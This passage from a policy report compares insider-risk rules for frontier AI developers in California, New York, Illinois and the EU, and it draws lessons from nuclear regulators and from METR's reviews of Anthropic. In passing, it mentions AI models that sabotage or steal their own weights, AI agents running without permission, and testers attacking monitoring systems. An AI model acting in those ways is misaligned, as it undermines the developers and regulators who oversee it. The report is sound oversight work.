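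The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer can therefore discount information found in textbooks, but not help that is otherwise available only from a competitor's chatbot. The marginal standard that Delaney and colleagues favour does allow developers to discount such help, so a developer that wants to use one uplift trial for both the definition and this standard would also need a control group without AI.

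The worst gap in the reporting rules concerns stolen model weights. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the theft of weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If an engineer sold a complete copy of the weights to a foreign government, the theft would not require a report until it had led to death or injury, and by then the state could do little about it.

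The act doesn't define internal use, so it is also unclear whether contractors' work counts. Giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so the rules on releases don't cover contractors who rate a model's answers. Treating their work as internal use would be sensible, but a developer that takes "internal" to mean "by employees" could leave contractors out, as Anthropic did in its February report.

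SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This exception would protect many honest mistakes, but a developer that rated its insider risk as very low without listing who can access its models might struggle to show that the rating was reasonable.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains how amendments brought the act closer to California's SB 53. In the amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, the ten topics and the definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident are nearly the same as California's. But New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, so Company B's vague promise is less likely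 to be enough there.

New York's summaries go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services and are due quarterly unless that office agrees to another schedule. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. It could therefore ask for headcounts or the results of insider tests without new legislation.

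The act's protection for confidential summaries appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts reports of internal-use assessments from the state's disclosure law, but it cites the section on published plans instead of the next section, which contains the duty to send summaries. A court would probably understand what the legislature meant, but a developer would still want the reference corrected before sending the state a list of its weak points.

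The state laws may not last in their present form. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warned in April that a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and that New York's and California's could be prime targets. SB 53 already does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. That exception could affect evidence about models for national security work, such as Claude Gov.

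### Audits in Illinois

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). As of July 2026, neither California nor New York required such audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

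The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois SB 315) gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no notes or copies. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit report must include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls.

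Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. That is true of the processes the company chose to promise. If Company A's plan requires two-person authorisation and staff routinely skip it, the auditor should find out. But the auditor checks compliance with the act, which sets no minimum standard for protecting weights from staff. Company B could therefore pass even if the auditor thought its controls were poor.

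The state may also see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The developer may make the permitted redactions even if either office asks for the report. A separate clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters apparently expected the state to hold some. Unless the state obtains an unredacted report, the auditor could be the only outsider who reads the sections on insiders.

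### The European rules

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. Providers may meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice or show compliance by other means (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). In Appendix 4.4 of the Code, signatories commit to "protect against insider threats", including theft or sabotage carried out by models themselves. The three states have no such standard for insider protection. METR's example framework based on the Code (2025) lists encryption of the weights, limits on unmonitored internal access to them, and measures against insider threats. The requirement doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model on the market, since a thief could download the better model instead.

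The Code contains a benchmark for this broad standard. In the version reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to match "at least the state of the art". If leading developers let 40 people access their weights, a signatory that lets 500 would have to justify the difference. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code may also shape what other countries expect.

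Signatories report to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. Delaney and colleagues quote three relevant measures:

- **Measure 7.1** requires a description of how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including for developing, overseeing or evaluating other models.
- **Measure 7.2** requires a detailed justification for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable.
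- **Measure 7.3** requires a description of all the security measures the developer has put in place.

Together these come close to a safety case. The evidence is the weakest part, because describing a control does not test whether it works.

The Code requires a signatory to assess the risks fully before it places a model on the EU market, and again when certain conditions arise. Staff may have used the model for months before the first full assessment is due. The Code mentions models that a developer is developing or using, but Delaney and colleagues think it is unclear whether the act itself covers purely internal use.

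The AI Office handles these filings under the act's confidentiality rules in Article 78. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also had the power to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. These powers could produce better evidence than a summary, because the Commission can ask about things the developer would rather leave out.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
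|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Signatories with the most capable models |
| What they file confidentially | A summary of any internal-use risk assessment | The same | The same | A justification of the risk and a description of all security measures |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency | European AI Office |
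| How often | Quarterly, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Quarterly, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Quarterly, or on a schedule the agency agrees to | Before a model goes on the market, with later updates |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Duty to protect against insiders | Follow its own plan | Follow its own plan | Follow its own plan, with a yearly audit | Protect against insider threats |

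### A separate annex for insider evidence

The state laws don't specify which evidence about its staff a developer should submit. Delaney and colleagues try to fill this gap with a template that would suit California, New York and the EU. They propose that developers put the evidence about insiders in a confidential annex, which would go to the regulator but be left out of the public version of the report. Evidence about misbehaving AI models would go in the main report, which is more suitable for a public summary.

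They make this separation because details about access rules, monitoring and vetting could help a malicious insider. An employee who knows which systems the company monitors closely can plan around them. For the same reason, companies rarely publish penetration test results. Delaney and colleagues add that an AI model might also read a published report, and that developers should consider this when deciding what to redact.

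The annex would keep facts from the public but not from the regulator. Delaney and colleagues think that when a regulator has the legal authority to ask for important safety information, a developer generally shouldn't withhold it merely because it is confidential. They also want developers to include the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions. In an annex about stolen weights, a developer might have to write that its testers had only three weeks, or that a vendor refused to share its vetting records.

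The developer should also explain omissions, so that a regulator can tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. Delaney and colleagues give the example of METR's assessment of GPT-5, in which METR stated openly that the model's limited abilities made certain sabotage tests unnecessary. This rule would not have revealed Anthropic's omission of its feedback platforms, because Anthropic hadn't noticed the omission and so couldn't have explained it. A standard form would have been more likely to reveal it. The template includes a count of contractors at each level of access, so someone at Anthropic would have had to find out that the number was about 50,000.

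Developers could submit such an annex through the confidential channel that California's Office of Emergency Services must already provide for their summaries. The law requires only a summary, so a full annex would be voluntary. A developer should therefore ask the office to confirm that the records exemption covers the whole document before sending the annex.

### The fourteen-day update

Under Delaney and colleagues' schedule, a developer first asks whether an internal system poses a higher risk than anything it has released, for example because the system is more capable or has fewer safeguards. If so, the developer asks whether anything has invalidated its previous safety case, such as a rise in means, motive or opportunity, or a serious incident it did not foresee. If something has, the developer has 14 days to send the regulator an update, which can cover only the parts that changed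 if the rest of the case still holds. If nothing has, the developer asks whether three months have passed since its last report. A quarterly report may largely repeat the previous one, with new headcounts and incidents.

Suppose a developer files its annex on 1 March and gives 200 more engineers access to the weights on 10 April. The regulator would learn of this by 24 April under the proposal, but not until the beginning of June on a purely quarterly schedule. If changes happen at random times, a quarterly schedule delays reports by about six and a half weeks on average.

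The proposal doesn't specify when the 14 days begin if the developer learns of a problem late. Anthropic's filters were off for eleven months before the company noticed, so a deadline counted from the failure would have passed long before then. The 14 days have to start at discovery, and the update should include how long the problem had existed.

Fourteen days is also a long time to leave a known weakness open. Even if a cap on outgoing data slowed the theft of the weights to 44 hours, a thief could finish long before the update was due. The developer should therefore restrict the affected access at once and use the two weeks to write the update. Delaney and colleagues stress that risk reports do not replace safeguards.

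### What secrecy can hide

The main objection to a confidential annex is that it can hide weak protection as well as details useful to thieves. Suppose ten developers file annexes, and three of them each let more than 500 people, acting alone, copy the weights. Customers, investors and the companies' own staff could press those three to improve if this were public. When it is confidential, only the regulator can, and the state laws give it no minimum standard to enforce. Confidentiality is easier to defend under the EU's Code, because the AI Office can compare what it reads with a requirement.

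The regulator also needs staff who can understand an annex. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering their acts, which should help pay for experts but doesn't guarantee that the states can hire them.

Secrecy also protects less than it seems to, because the most dangerous insiders are often the people who run the controls and already know where those controls are weak. A confidential annex mainly keeps details from less well-placed employees and from outsiders looking for someone to recruit. That is worthwhile, but it doesn't justify hiding facts that would help neither group, such as whether the company vets its contractors at all.

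Regulators could publish some findings without naming companies. From 2028, New York's office must produce a yearly report, which may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, as long as this doesn't compromise security or trade secrets. For example, it could report that three of ten developers let one person acting alone copy the model weights. The three companies would still escape public criticism, but legislators would know about the problem.

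### A sample division of the evidence

Delaney and colleagues would have developers share most evidence about insider risk only with regulators. A developer could safely publish more than that by withholding only the facts that would help someone choose a target, time or method of attack. For example, it could publish how many people can reach the weights, which would help a thief very little, but withhold their names, which someone trying to recruit an insider could use as a list of targets. The table below applies this test to the main kinds of evidence.

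| Evidence | Public summary | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Its full wording, including which insiders it excludes | The roles and systems behind each exclusion |
| Access | Approximate numbers who can reach the weights or helpful-only models, with contractors counted separately | Exact numbers for each system, and everyone who can grant access |
| Two-person authorisation | Whether it covers every copy of the weights, and how many exceptions staff used last quarter | Where the exceptions apply, and how often approvers refused planted requests |
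| Insider tests | Who ran them, when, how many attempts they made and how many succeeded | The methods, the weaknesses found and the progress of repairs |
| Monitoring | The share of employees and contractors whose use of models the company logs | Gaps, sampling rates and response times |
| Vetting | Which groups the company checks before they get access, including vendors' staff | What the checks look for, and what each vendor's checks can miss |
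| Broken rules | The yearly total, if it is large enough to identify nobody | Causes, repeat offenders and what the company did about them |
| Incidents | What happened, how long it lasted and who noticed | Technical details, and any weakness that remains |

Some facts should move from the annex to the public summary over time. If testers manage to take a dummy model out of the company, announcing it immediately could encourage a real thief to look for the same weakness. Once the company has fixed the weakness and tested the fix, there is little reason to keep the result secret. Anthropic published its failures with contractors after it had closed both gaps, and other developers could then check their own platforms. A developer could set a six-month limit, after which it must publish the result or explain to the regulator why it can't.

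The public summary also has to be consistent with the annex. For example, a summary might say "Testers made 30 attempts to remove the weights, and none succeeded" when the annex shows that the tests left out the cloud provider's copies. The summary can disclose that the tests did not cover every copy without saying which ones they missed. Without that disclosure, the sentence could mislead readers even though it is accurate, and California, New York and Illinois all prohibit materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

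## How a regulator can test evidence it cannot publish

When a developer puts its evidence in a confidential annex, outside critics can't check it, so the regulator has to find the mistakes itself. Nuclear regulators have been in this position for decades. A power plant can't publish its patrol routes or the blind spots in its alarms, but the regulator still has to check that the guards could stop an attack and that the staff are unlikely to help with one.

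### American rules on nuclear insiders

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, every reactor operator must run an insider mitigation programme. The programme must assess whether people are trustworthy before they get unescorted access and for as long as they keep it. It must also put several layers of protection between an insider and the reactor core or spent fuel.

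The operator describes the programme in a security plan, which the commission approves. The operator doesn't have to submit its detailed procedures for approval, but inspectors may examine them. If a commission representative asks, the operator must also demonstrate that its staff can do what the plan requires. The regulator therefore has a description of the programme and sees much of the supporting evidence by visiting the plant.

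The Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* lists the checks on staff. They cover identity, past jobs, credit, criminal record and references, and include a psychological assessment. Colleagues must report worrying behaviour, and a supervisor reviews each person every year. These checks have the weaknesses of any vetting, and Sharif Mobley got unescorted access at American plants under earlier rules. An AI regulator could learn more from the requirements for how operators run the checks:

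- A manager re-approves the list of people who may enter each vital area at least every 31 days, and the list may include only those who still need to go in.
- Operators repeat criminal and credit checks every five years for most staff, but every three for those who grant access, manage security or administer the plant's networks.
- The people who carry out background checks must pass checks themselves.
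- Independent auditors examine the whole programme about every two years, and operators audit off-site vendors' part in it about every year. Vendors' contracts must allow unannounced audits.
- Someone who is refused access learns the grounds and can ask for an impartial internal review, but stays out in the meantime.

Most of these requirements leave a dated record, so an inspector can test them without judging anyone's character. If the manager last approved the list 50 days ago, the operator has broken the rule, even if everyone on the list is loyal.

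The NRC's *Insider Mitigation Program* (2022) advises operators to address both the intent and the capability of potential insiders. It warns that an operator who lets someone keep unescorted access despite questionable behaviour is relying entirely on physical controls, searches and patrols. The guide is public, but some of its companion guides are not, including the one on active and passive insiders. The public can therefore read what a plant must achieve, but not the detailed advice on how to achieve it.

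### Who may read the secrets

American law has a category for unclassified security details of this kind, called Safeguards Information. *Protection of Safeguards Information*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, includes security plans, alarm layouts, patrol schedules, and the size and arrival times of response forces in this category. A reader generally needs a reason to know the information, an FBI criminal records check and a separate finding that he or she is trustworthy. The first page of each document names the official who decided to protect it and gives the date of the decision. An AI regulator could easily copy the rule about naming the official, which would make redactions easier to challenge because a specific person, rather than the company as a whole, would be responsible for each one.

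The rules also allow secrets to expire. Shipment schedules lose their protection ten days after the last shipment in a series. Inspection reports that reveal a weakness stay secret at least until the operator corrects it. Officials can then consider releasing the details, but they must take into account whether other plants have similar systems. AI developers may share cloud providers and data-labelling vendors, so a weakness that one developer has fixed may still exist at another. A regulator should privately warn the other developers and give them time to check before anyone publishes the details.

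### Mock attacks on power plants

The NRC tests security through mock attacks as well as documents. Its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes these attacks, known as force-on-force exercises, which the agency ran at each plant every three years. Inspectors first walked around the site, studied the defences and used a model of the plant to rehearse possible attacks. They then wrote scenarios aimed at potential weaknesses, with advice from serving members of the military's special operations command. A mock adversary force carried out the attack with simulated weapons against one team of guards, while a second team kept protecting the plant.

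In 2025, the agency ran 33 exercises at power plants and one fuel facility. It rated 30 effective, one marginal and two ineffective. The public report contains these totals, and a separate enclosure with the details goes only to authorised readers. Congress and the public can therefore see that the tests took place and that some plants failed, without learning how to repeat a successful attack.

The published ratings can still be misleading. The NRC grades inspection findings by colour, and green, the lowest grade, is for findings of "very low" significance. The eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025 all led to green findings. Someone who saw only the colours would not have guessed that a security force had failed to carry out its strategy effectively. A regulator should therefore publish test results as well as its judgement of how much they matter.

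The total number of findings is similarly hard to interpret. It fell by 48% in 2025, to 64, while the number of inspections fell from 180 to 162. The NRC attributes the decline largely to fewer findings in areas such as cybersecurity and access control, and partly to a change in how it inspects. In June 2025, it told inspectors to examine only the minimum number of samples unless a plant performed badly. Plants may have improved, but examining fewer samples also tends to produce fewer findings.

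In NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), a memorandum of 2 April, the commission gave operators a larger part in writing the exercise scenarios. After the present three-year cycle, the agency will stop running exercises and will instead observe one that the operator conducts. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the cut in security inspection resources at about 50%. NRC staff had also proposed dropping labels such as "effective" and "ineffective", which they said encourage a win-or-lose mentality (American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*). The commission agreed to describe outcomes in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses.

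The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticises the decision for ending independent tests that Congress required after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The NRC replies that resident inspectors will continue to watch daily security operations, and that the new process makes better use of operators' resources. No one yet knows whether the plants will be less safe. But an operator that helps choose the scenario can steer it away from a known weakness, even unintentionally, and an observer may not notice. If an AI regulator has the budget only to watch developers test themselves, it should at least choose the scenario and the date.

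### British security plans

Nuclear companies in Britain write security plans, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) approves the plans and inspects companies against them. Its inspectors use the *Security Assessment Principles for the Civil Nuclear Industry* (2022), which includes the trustworthiness of the workforce among its fundamental principles. A company must show that it has fully taken these principles into account. ONR (2022) calls the approach outcome-focused because the company chooses its own measures and has to show that they achieve the required result. This is close to a safety case, and one of ONR's guides includes "claims, arguments and evidence" in its list of terms.

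ONR's guides for inspectors cover more than checks at hiring. *Cooperation of Departments with responsibility for delivering vetting* deals with whether the departments that vet staff work with those that manage them afterwards. *Ongoing personnel security ‘aftercare’* covers the reports that companies must make about staff who have already passed vetting. Both are worth inspecting, because a warning sign is useless if the department that sees it doesn't tell the one that controls access.

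The British state has also vetted individuals itself. The UK Government's *The Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* (2003), as first made, required the Secretary of State to approve certain staff as "being of suitable character and integrity". According to the UK Government's older *Nuclear Industries Security Regulations*, the regulator carried out the clearances. A government can consult security records that a private employer can't see, which might help guard against foreign recruitment. But it would then be partly responsible for the vetting it inspects, so someone else should audit the clearances.

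An outcome-focused rule suits AI because developers' systems change too quickly for a fixed list of controls. It also requires more expertise from the regulator. A junior official can check whether a manager approved a list within 31 days, but only an expert can judge whether an unfamiliar set of controls would stop an engineer from taking the weights. A new regulator would do well to start with a few requirements that have deadlines, and add broader judgements as it hires people who can make them.

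### What carries over to AI

Giving the regulator a short plan and keeping detailed records on site for inspectors to examine would work well at an AI developer. So would the stricter checks for people who run the safeguards. The American access rules already cover people who could harm a plant's safety or security remotely by electronic means, even if they never enter the site.

Other parts of the nuclear system have no counterpart in AI regulation. A reactor can't operate without a licence, which depends on an approved security plan. No American state requires an AI developer to get its insider protections approved before it trains or uses a model. The NRC also defines the attackers that every plant must be able to defeat, whereas AI developers choose which attackers their safety case covers. A regulator could set a minimum set of insider threats that every developer must address, with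 the details in a confidential document, so that developers couldn't exclude the insiders they find hardest to stop.

Theft is also harder to discover, because a thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, whereas inspectors can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing. Three years between tests is also far too long for AI. Between February and June 2026, Anthropic completely changed its judgement of how much its best model could help well-resourced weapons developers.

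### How METR handled Anthropic's secrets

No regulator has yet published a review of an AI developer's evidence about its staff. The closest examples are METR's reviews of evidence about AI models, which provide useful lessons about procedure. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which is about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave a small METR team the full text, including five passages that it had removed from the public version. METR assessed the redactions by asking four questions:

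1. What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. Were its stated reasons accurate?
3. Did the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's?
4. Did any of the hidden text matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

Anthropic had labelled four of the redactions as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that the public-safety label should also have mentioned operational security. It would have published a little more of one passage. Overall, it found that the redacted text had little influence on its conclusions. A similar review of the six controls whose caveats Anthropic redacted in August could show the public whether those caveats undermine the company's claims, without revealing them.

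METR learned more by asking Anthropic to clarify more than two dozen points, some of which took several rounds of messages. Anthropic disclosed, for example, that an automated scan of its training environments had failed on 4% of them, and that staff had then done a basic check of those by hand. The written report had not mentioned the failure. METR did not assess whether the report should have included each such fact. Readers can see where a company has redacted a report but not where it has left something out, so a reviewer should comment on omissions as well as redactions.

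The exchange also improved the report. METR received the draft on 11 February and sent its own draft review on 25 February. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March, and METR then withdrew two significant objections and several minor ones. But if a reviewer publishes only the final assessment, readers can't tell what the company believed before anyone challenged it. METR published its reviews of both versions, and a regulator could at least keep both on file.

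Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic checked the review for sensitive information, and it had a general right to veto publication. In practice, METR rephrased one minor point, which it says did not affect any major conclusion. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact a review but not veto it. That is the right aim, because a company would probably veto the least favourable reviews.

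A critical review can still get published. METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. This finding is more specific than a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". A regulator should not accept a developer's conclusion on inadequate evidence, even though the conclusion may be true.

### Private reports and a public one

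METR used different terms for a larger exercise, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start running without permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

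The public report opens with a statement from METR that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. The statement is useful because METR is vouching for something readers can't check. But METR's judgement about which redactions were important was subjective, and it acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text.

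METR also acknowledges that any company could leave without public notice until it had approved the release of its information. Suppose six companies join such an exercise and the two with the worst results leave. The public would read about the other four and might conclude that the industry is doing well. METR names four participants, but under these rules a reader can't know whether there was a fifth. A regulator with legal powers shouldn't let companies leave unannounced, and a voluntary reviewer could name the participants at the start.

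METR also says that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and did not consider very relevant. Each decision may have been reasonable, but together they probably made the report more favorable to the companies. A regulator that can demand records has less reason to make such concessions.

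### Anthropic's review rules and embedded evaluators

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides for outside review of its Risk Reports in certain circumstances, and the reviewers see an unredacted or minimally redacted text. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is outside Anthropic's management, has a say in choosing the reviewers. But the reviewers examine a report that Anthropic wrote, and the February report omitted the contractors on Anthropic's feedback platforms entirely. Reviewers assessing insider risk therefore need access to the records behind the report.

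Embedded evaluators, who come from outside organisations but work inside a developer, could provide that access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to hosting them. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. The METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system had already shown how much an outsider with internal access can find.

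These are promises by two companies, and their value for insider risk depends on the terms. An evaluator who studies only the models could work on site for a year without seeing a list of who can copy them. The agreement should allow her to examine permissions and exceptions, speak to staff alone, and report to a regulator or publish her findings without the company's consent. It should also specify who can remove her, because she would be a weak check on a chief executive who could do so at a day's notice.

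### A review of an invented developer

Suppose a developer called Larkfield files an annex with this claim:

> From 1 January to 30 June 2027, the chance that an employee or contractor takes the full weights of our main model out of the company's control is below 0.5%, excluding anyone helped by a foreign intelligence service.

Larkfield says that 48 people can access the weights, that two of them must approve each use, and that testers failed in all 30 attempts to take a dummy file out. It puts the risk of theft at no more than about 0.23%, assuming, as in the calculation for Model A, that each person has a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised and that a compromised person would try to steal the weights once.

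A regulator sends three reviewers. They first check whether Larkfield's inventory of systems is complete, because careful work on the listed systems is of little use if others are missing. They compare the inventory with Larkfield's payments to cloud providers and vendors, and find that one vendor keeps a backup copy of the weights that the inventory omits. Thirteen of the vendor's workers have the same permissions as Larkfield's engineers, which brings the number of people with access to 61.

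Next, the reviewers trace each claim to the raw records. They watch an engineer export the list of permissions, since a spreadsheet that managers prepared for the visit could contain old or selected data. They also check that everything in the records appears in the annex, because tracing the annex's claims can expose false statements but not omissions. The testers' original notes show that all 30 attempts were aimed at the main copies and none at the backup.

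Larkfield logged 600 uses of the weights in the past six months, and the reviewers then check 60 of them, picked at random. Three have no second approval. The best estimate is that 5% of all uses broke the rule, but with a sample this small the true share could be from about 1% to 14%.

Sample size matters even more when violations are rare. If only 12 of the 600 uses had lacked approval, a sample of 60 would have had about a 72% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 about a 97% chance. The reviewers can also pick suspicious cases, such as uses by executives or in the middle of the night. This may expose more problems, but the reviewers should report these cases separately because they are weak evidence of how common the problems are.

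To find out why the approvals are missing, the reviewers interview 12 people without managers or company lawyers in the room. They choose the interviewees themselves and ask everyone the same questions, so that management can't easily work out who revealed what. Five engineers mention an emergency procedure that lets one person access the weights when the service is down. Managers had called it rare, but the engineers say somebody uses it about once a week. Interviews are good at revealing habits of this kind. Staff at the Russian institute, for example, could have told an interviewer that the radiation detector was switched off.

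The regulator now commissions its own test, using testers who have never worked for Larkfield. All 20 attempts start with the emergency procedure and aim at a dummy file in the backup, because a real thief would choose the easiest route and a mixed set of attempts would be misleading. The testers open the file alone every time, but the limits on outgoing data stop every transfer.

Twenty failed attempts rule out a success rate above about 14%. The chance that at least one of the 61 people is compromised in six months is about 3%, so the risk of theft is at most about 0.42% on Larkfield's assumptions. The claim still holds, but two-person authorisation contributed nothing to the result, so Larkfield is relying on one barrier rather than the two its annex described.

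Two reviewers would accept the case with conditions, but the third would reject it. She points out that the 0.1% chance of compromise is a guess, and that at 0.2% the upper limit would be about 0.8%, above the threshold. The regulator records her reasons beside the majority's. If Larkfield later has an incident, the regulator's successors can see whether anyone anticipated the problem. A record of dissent also makes it harder for a senior official to overrule the experts quietly.

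The regulator accepts the case on condition that Larkfield requires a second approval even in emergencies, corrects its inventory, and passes a new test within 60 days. The acceptance lapses if Larkfield misses a deadline, so that the conditions are enforced. The regulator would have accepted the case outright if the annex had matched the records and the controls had worked as described. It would have rejected the case if a tester had removed the file, if Larkfield had knowingly left out the backup, or if the company had refused to show its raw records. Under current state laws, a rejection would not by itself stop the company from using its model, but it would give good reason to investigate whether the company's public statements were misleading.

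### Ways to see the evidence

The regulator in this example used a filed annex, an inspection and outside testers. Each way of seeing the evidence has different strengths.

| Method | Depth | Independence | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed copy | Limited to what the developer wrote | The regulator reads it, but the developer selects the contents | High if one office stores many companies' annexes |
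| Inspection on site | Raw records, systems and staff, but only for a few days | Strong if inspectors choose what to see | Low, since documents stay in the building |
| Cleared assessor, an outside expert whom the government has vetted | Weeks of specialist work | Strong if the government appoints and pays the assessor | Moderate, and easier to control with few assessors |
| Private auditor | Potentially deep, but within the terms of the audit | Weaker if the developer chooses and pays the firm | Moderate, and higher if the firm also serves competitors |
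| Embedded evaluator | Deepest, because the evaluator sees ordinary working days | May weaken as the evaluator befriends the staff | High, because the evaluator becomes an insider |

A developer will often prefer to keep documents on its own premises, as Illinois lets it do with its auditors. This reduces leaks, but if the developer also bans notes and copies, a reviewer will struggle to compare this year's access list with last year's or to prove later that the developer changed a record. The developer could store the reviewer's notes in a sealed file while the regulator keeps a code that would reveal any change to them, as with tamper-evident training records.

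For most developers, the best combination is probably a short filed annex, unannounced inspections, and cleared assessors for technical tests. This keeps the most sensitive details with the company and gives the regulator enough information to notice changes between visits. Private auditors can add routine checks that a small agency has no time for.

### The regulator's own insiders

A regulator that stores annexes from ten developers is an attractive target. Anyone who recruits one of its officials might learn which companies have weak monitoring and which staff could be easiest to approach. The regulator therefore needs its own access list, logs and vetting, and somebody outside it should audit them. The American nuclear rules are a good starting point, since they apply to the people who conduct background checks as well as the people being checked.

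The agency can limit the damage from a compromised reviewer by dividing the annexes among its reviewers. Suppose it has 30 reviewers, each with a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised, and count each annex seen by a compromised reviewer as one exposure. If every reviewer can read all ten companies' annexes, the expected number of exposures is 0.3 a year. If each can read only one, it is 0.03. The drawback is that reviewers learn less from comparing developers. For example, a reviewer who has seen nine developers log every use of the weights would ask the tenth why it doesn't. A few senior staff could keep a table of such practices without the details an attacker needs.

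Reviewers may also favour the companies they oversee, especially if they hope to work there. An agency can ban them from holding shares in AI developers, impose a waiting period before they take a job at one, and rotate them between companies. It takes months to understand a developer's systems, so it is better to rotate one member of a team at a time.

### Too few experts, and auditors with clients

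The people best able to test a developer's controls mostly work for developers or for security firms that pay far more than a state agency. Even the NRC's inspectors rely on outside contractors for support in cybersecurity, which accounted for 41 of the agency's 61 findings at power plants in 2025. The commission has told staff to assess whether they could do the work in-house by 2029, and to identify gaps in expertise and training.

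METR's small team took two weeks to produce a draft review of one Anthropic report, which gives a rough idea of the workload. If ten developers filed quarterly and each annex took a team two weeks, the regulator would need 80 team-weeks a year, or nearly two full-time teams. That would cover reading and questions, but no interviews or tests. With one team, the regulator could review every annex briefly and fully inspect a few, some chosen at random and some because of a warning sign, so that no developer could be sure of avoiding full inspection.

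States could also share staff, or one state could accept another's test results. The nuclear rules let operators share audits of the same vendor, provided each operator checks what the shared audit left out. Similar sharing would suit cloud providers and data-labelling vendors, which might otherwise receive nearly identical visits from every state and client.

Private auditors can supply expertise, but a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Illinois doesn't let the auditor's fee depend on the result, but such a rule removes only the most obvious incentive. It would be better if the regulator assigned the auditor and paid it from a fund to which all large developers contribute. If the law lets the developer choose the auditor, the regulator could repeat a random part of each audit. Suppose an auditor reports that all 60 sampled uses of the weights had a valid approval.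 If officials recheck 20 of them and find that two had no valid approval, they have good reason to distrust the rest of the audit and may also need to recheck the auditor's work for other clients.

### What the public should still be told

The public can't repeat a confidential review, but it can judge whether the reviewers had a fair chance to find problems. After each review, the regulator should publish what the reviewers examined, what the developer refused to show them, who chose and paid them, and whether anyone could block the result. It should report failed tests as failures. For Larkfield, once the company has fixed the emergency procedure, the statement could be as short as this:

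> The regulator appointed three reviewers to examine Larkfield's case about theft of its main model by staff and contractors. Larkfield gave them all the records they asked for and had no right to block this statement. Its list of people with access was incomplete. In all 20 tests of one procedure, a single person opened a dummy copy, but nobody removed it from the company. The regulator accepted the case with three conditions, which Larkfield has met. One reviewer would have rejected it. No information withheld from this statement would change its conclusions.

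All three reviewers, including the dissenter, must agree to the last sentence. If she thinks a withheld fact would change a reader's mind, the regulator should either publish the fact or disclose that the reviewers disagree about it.
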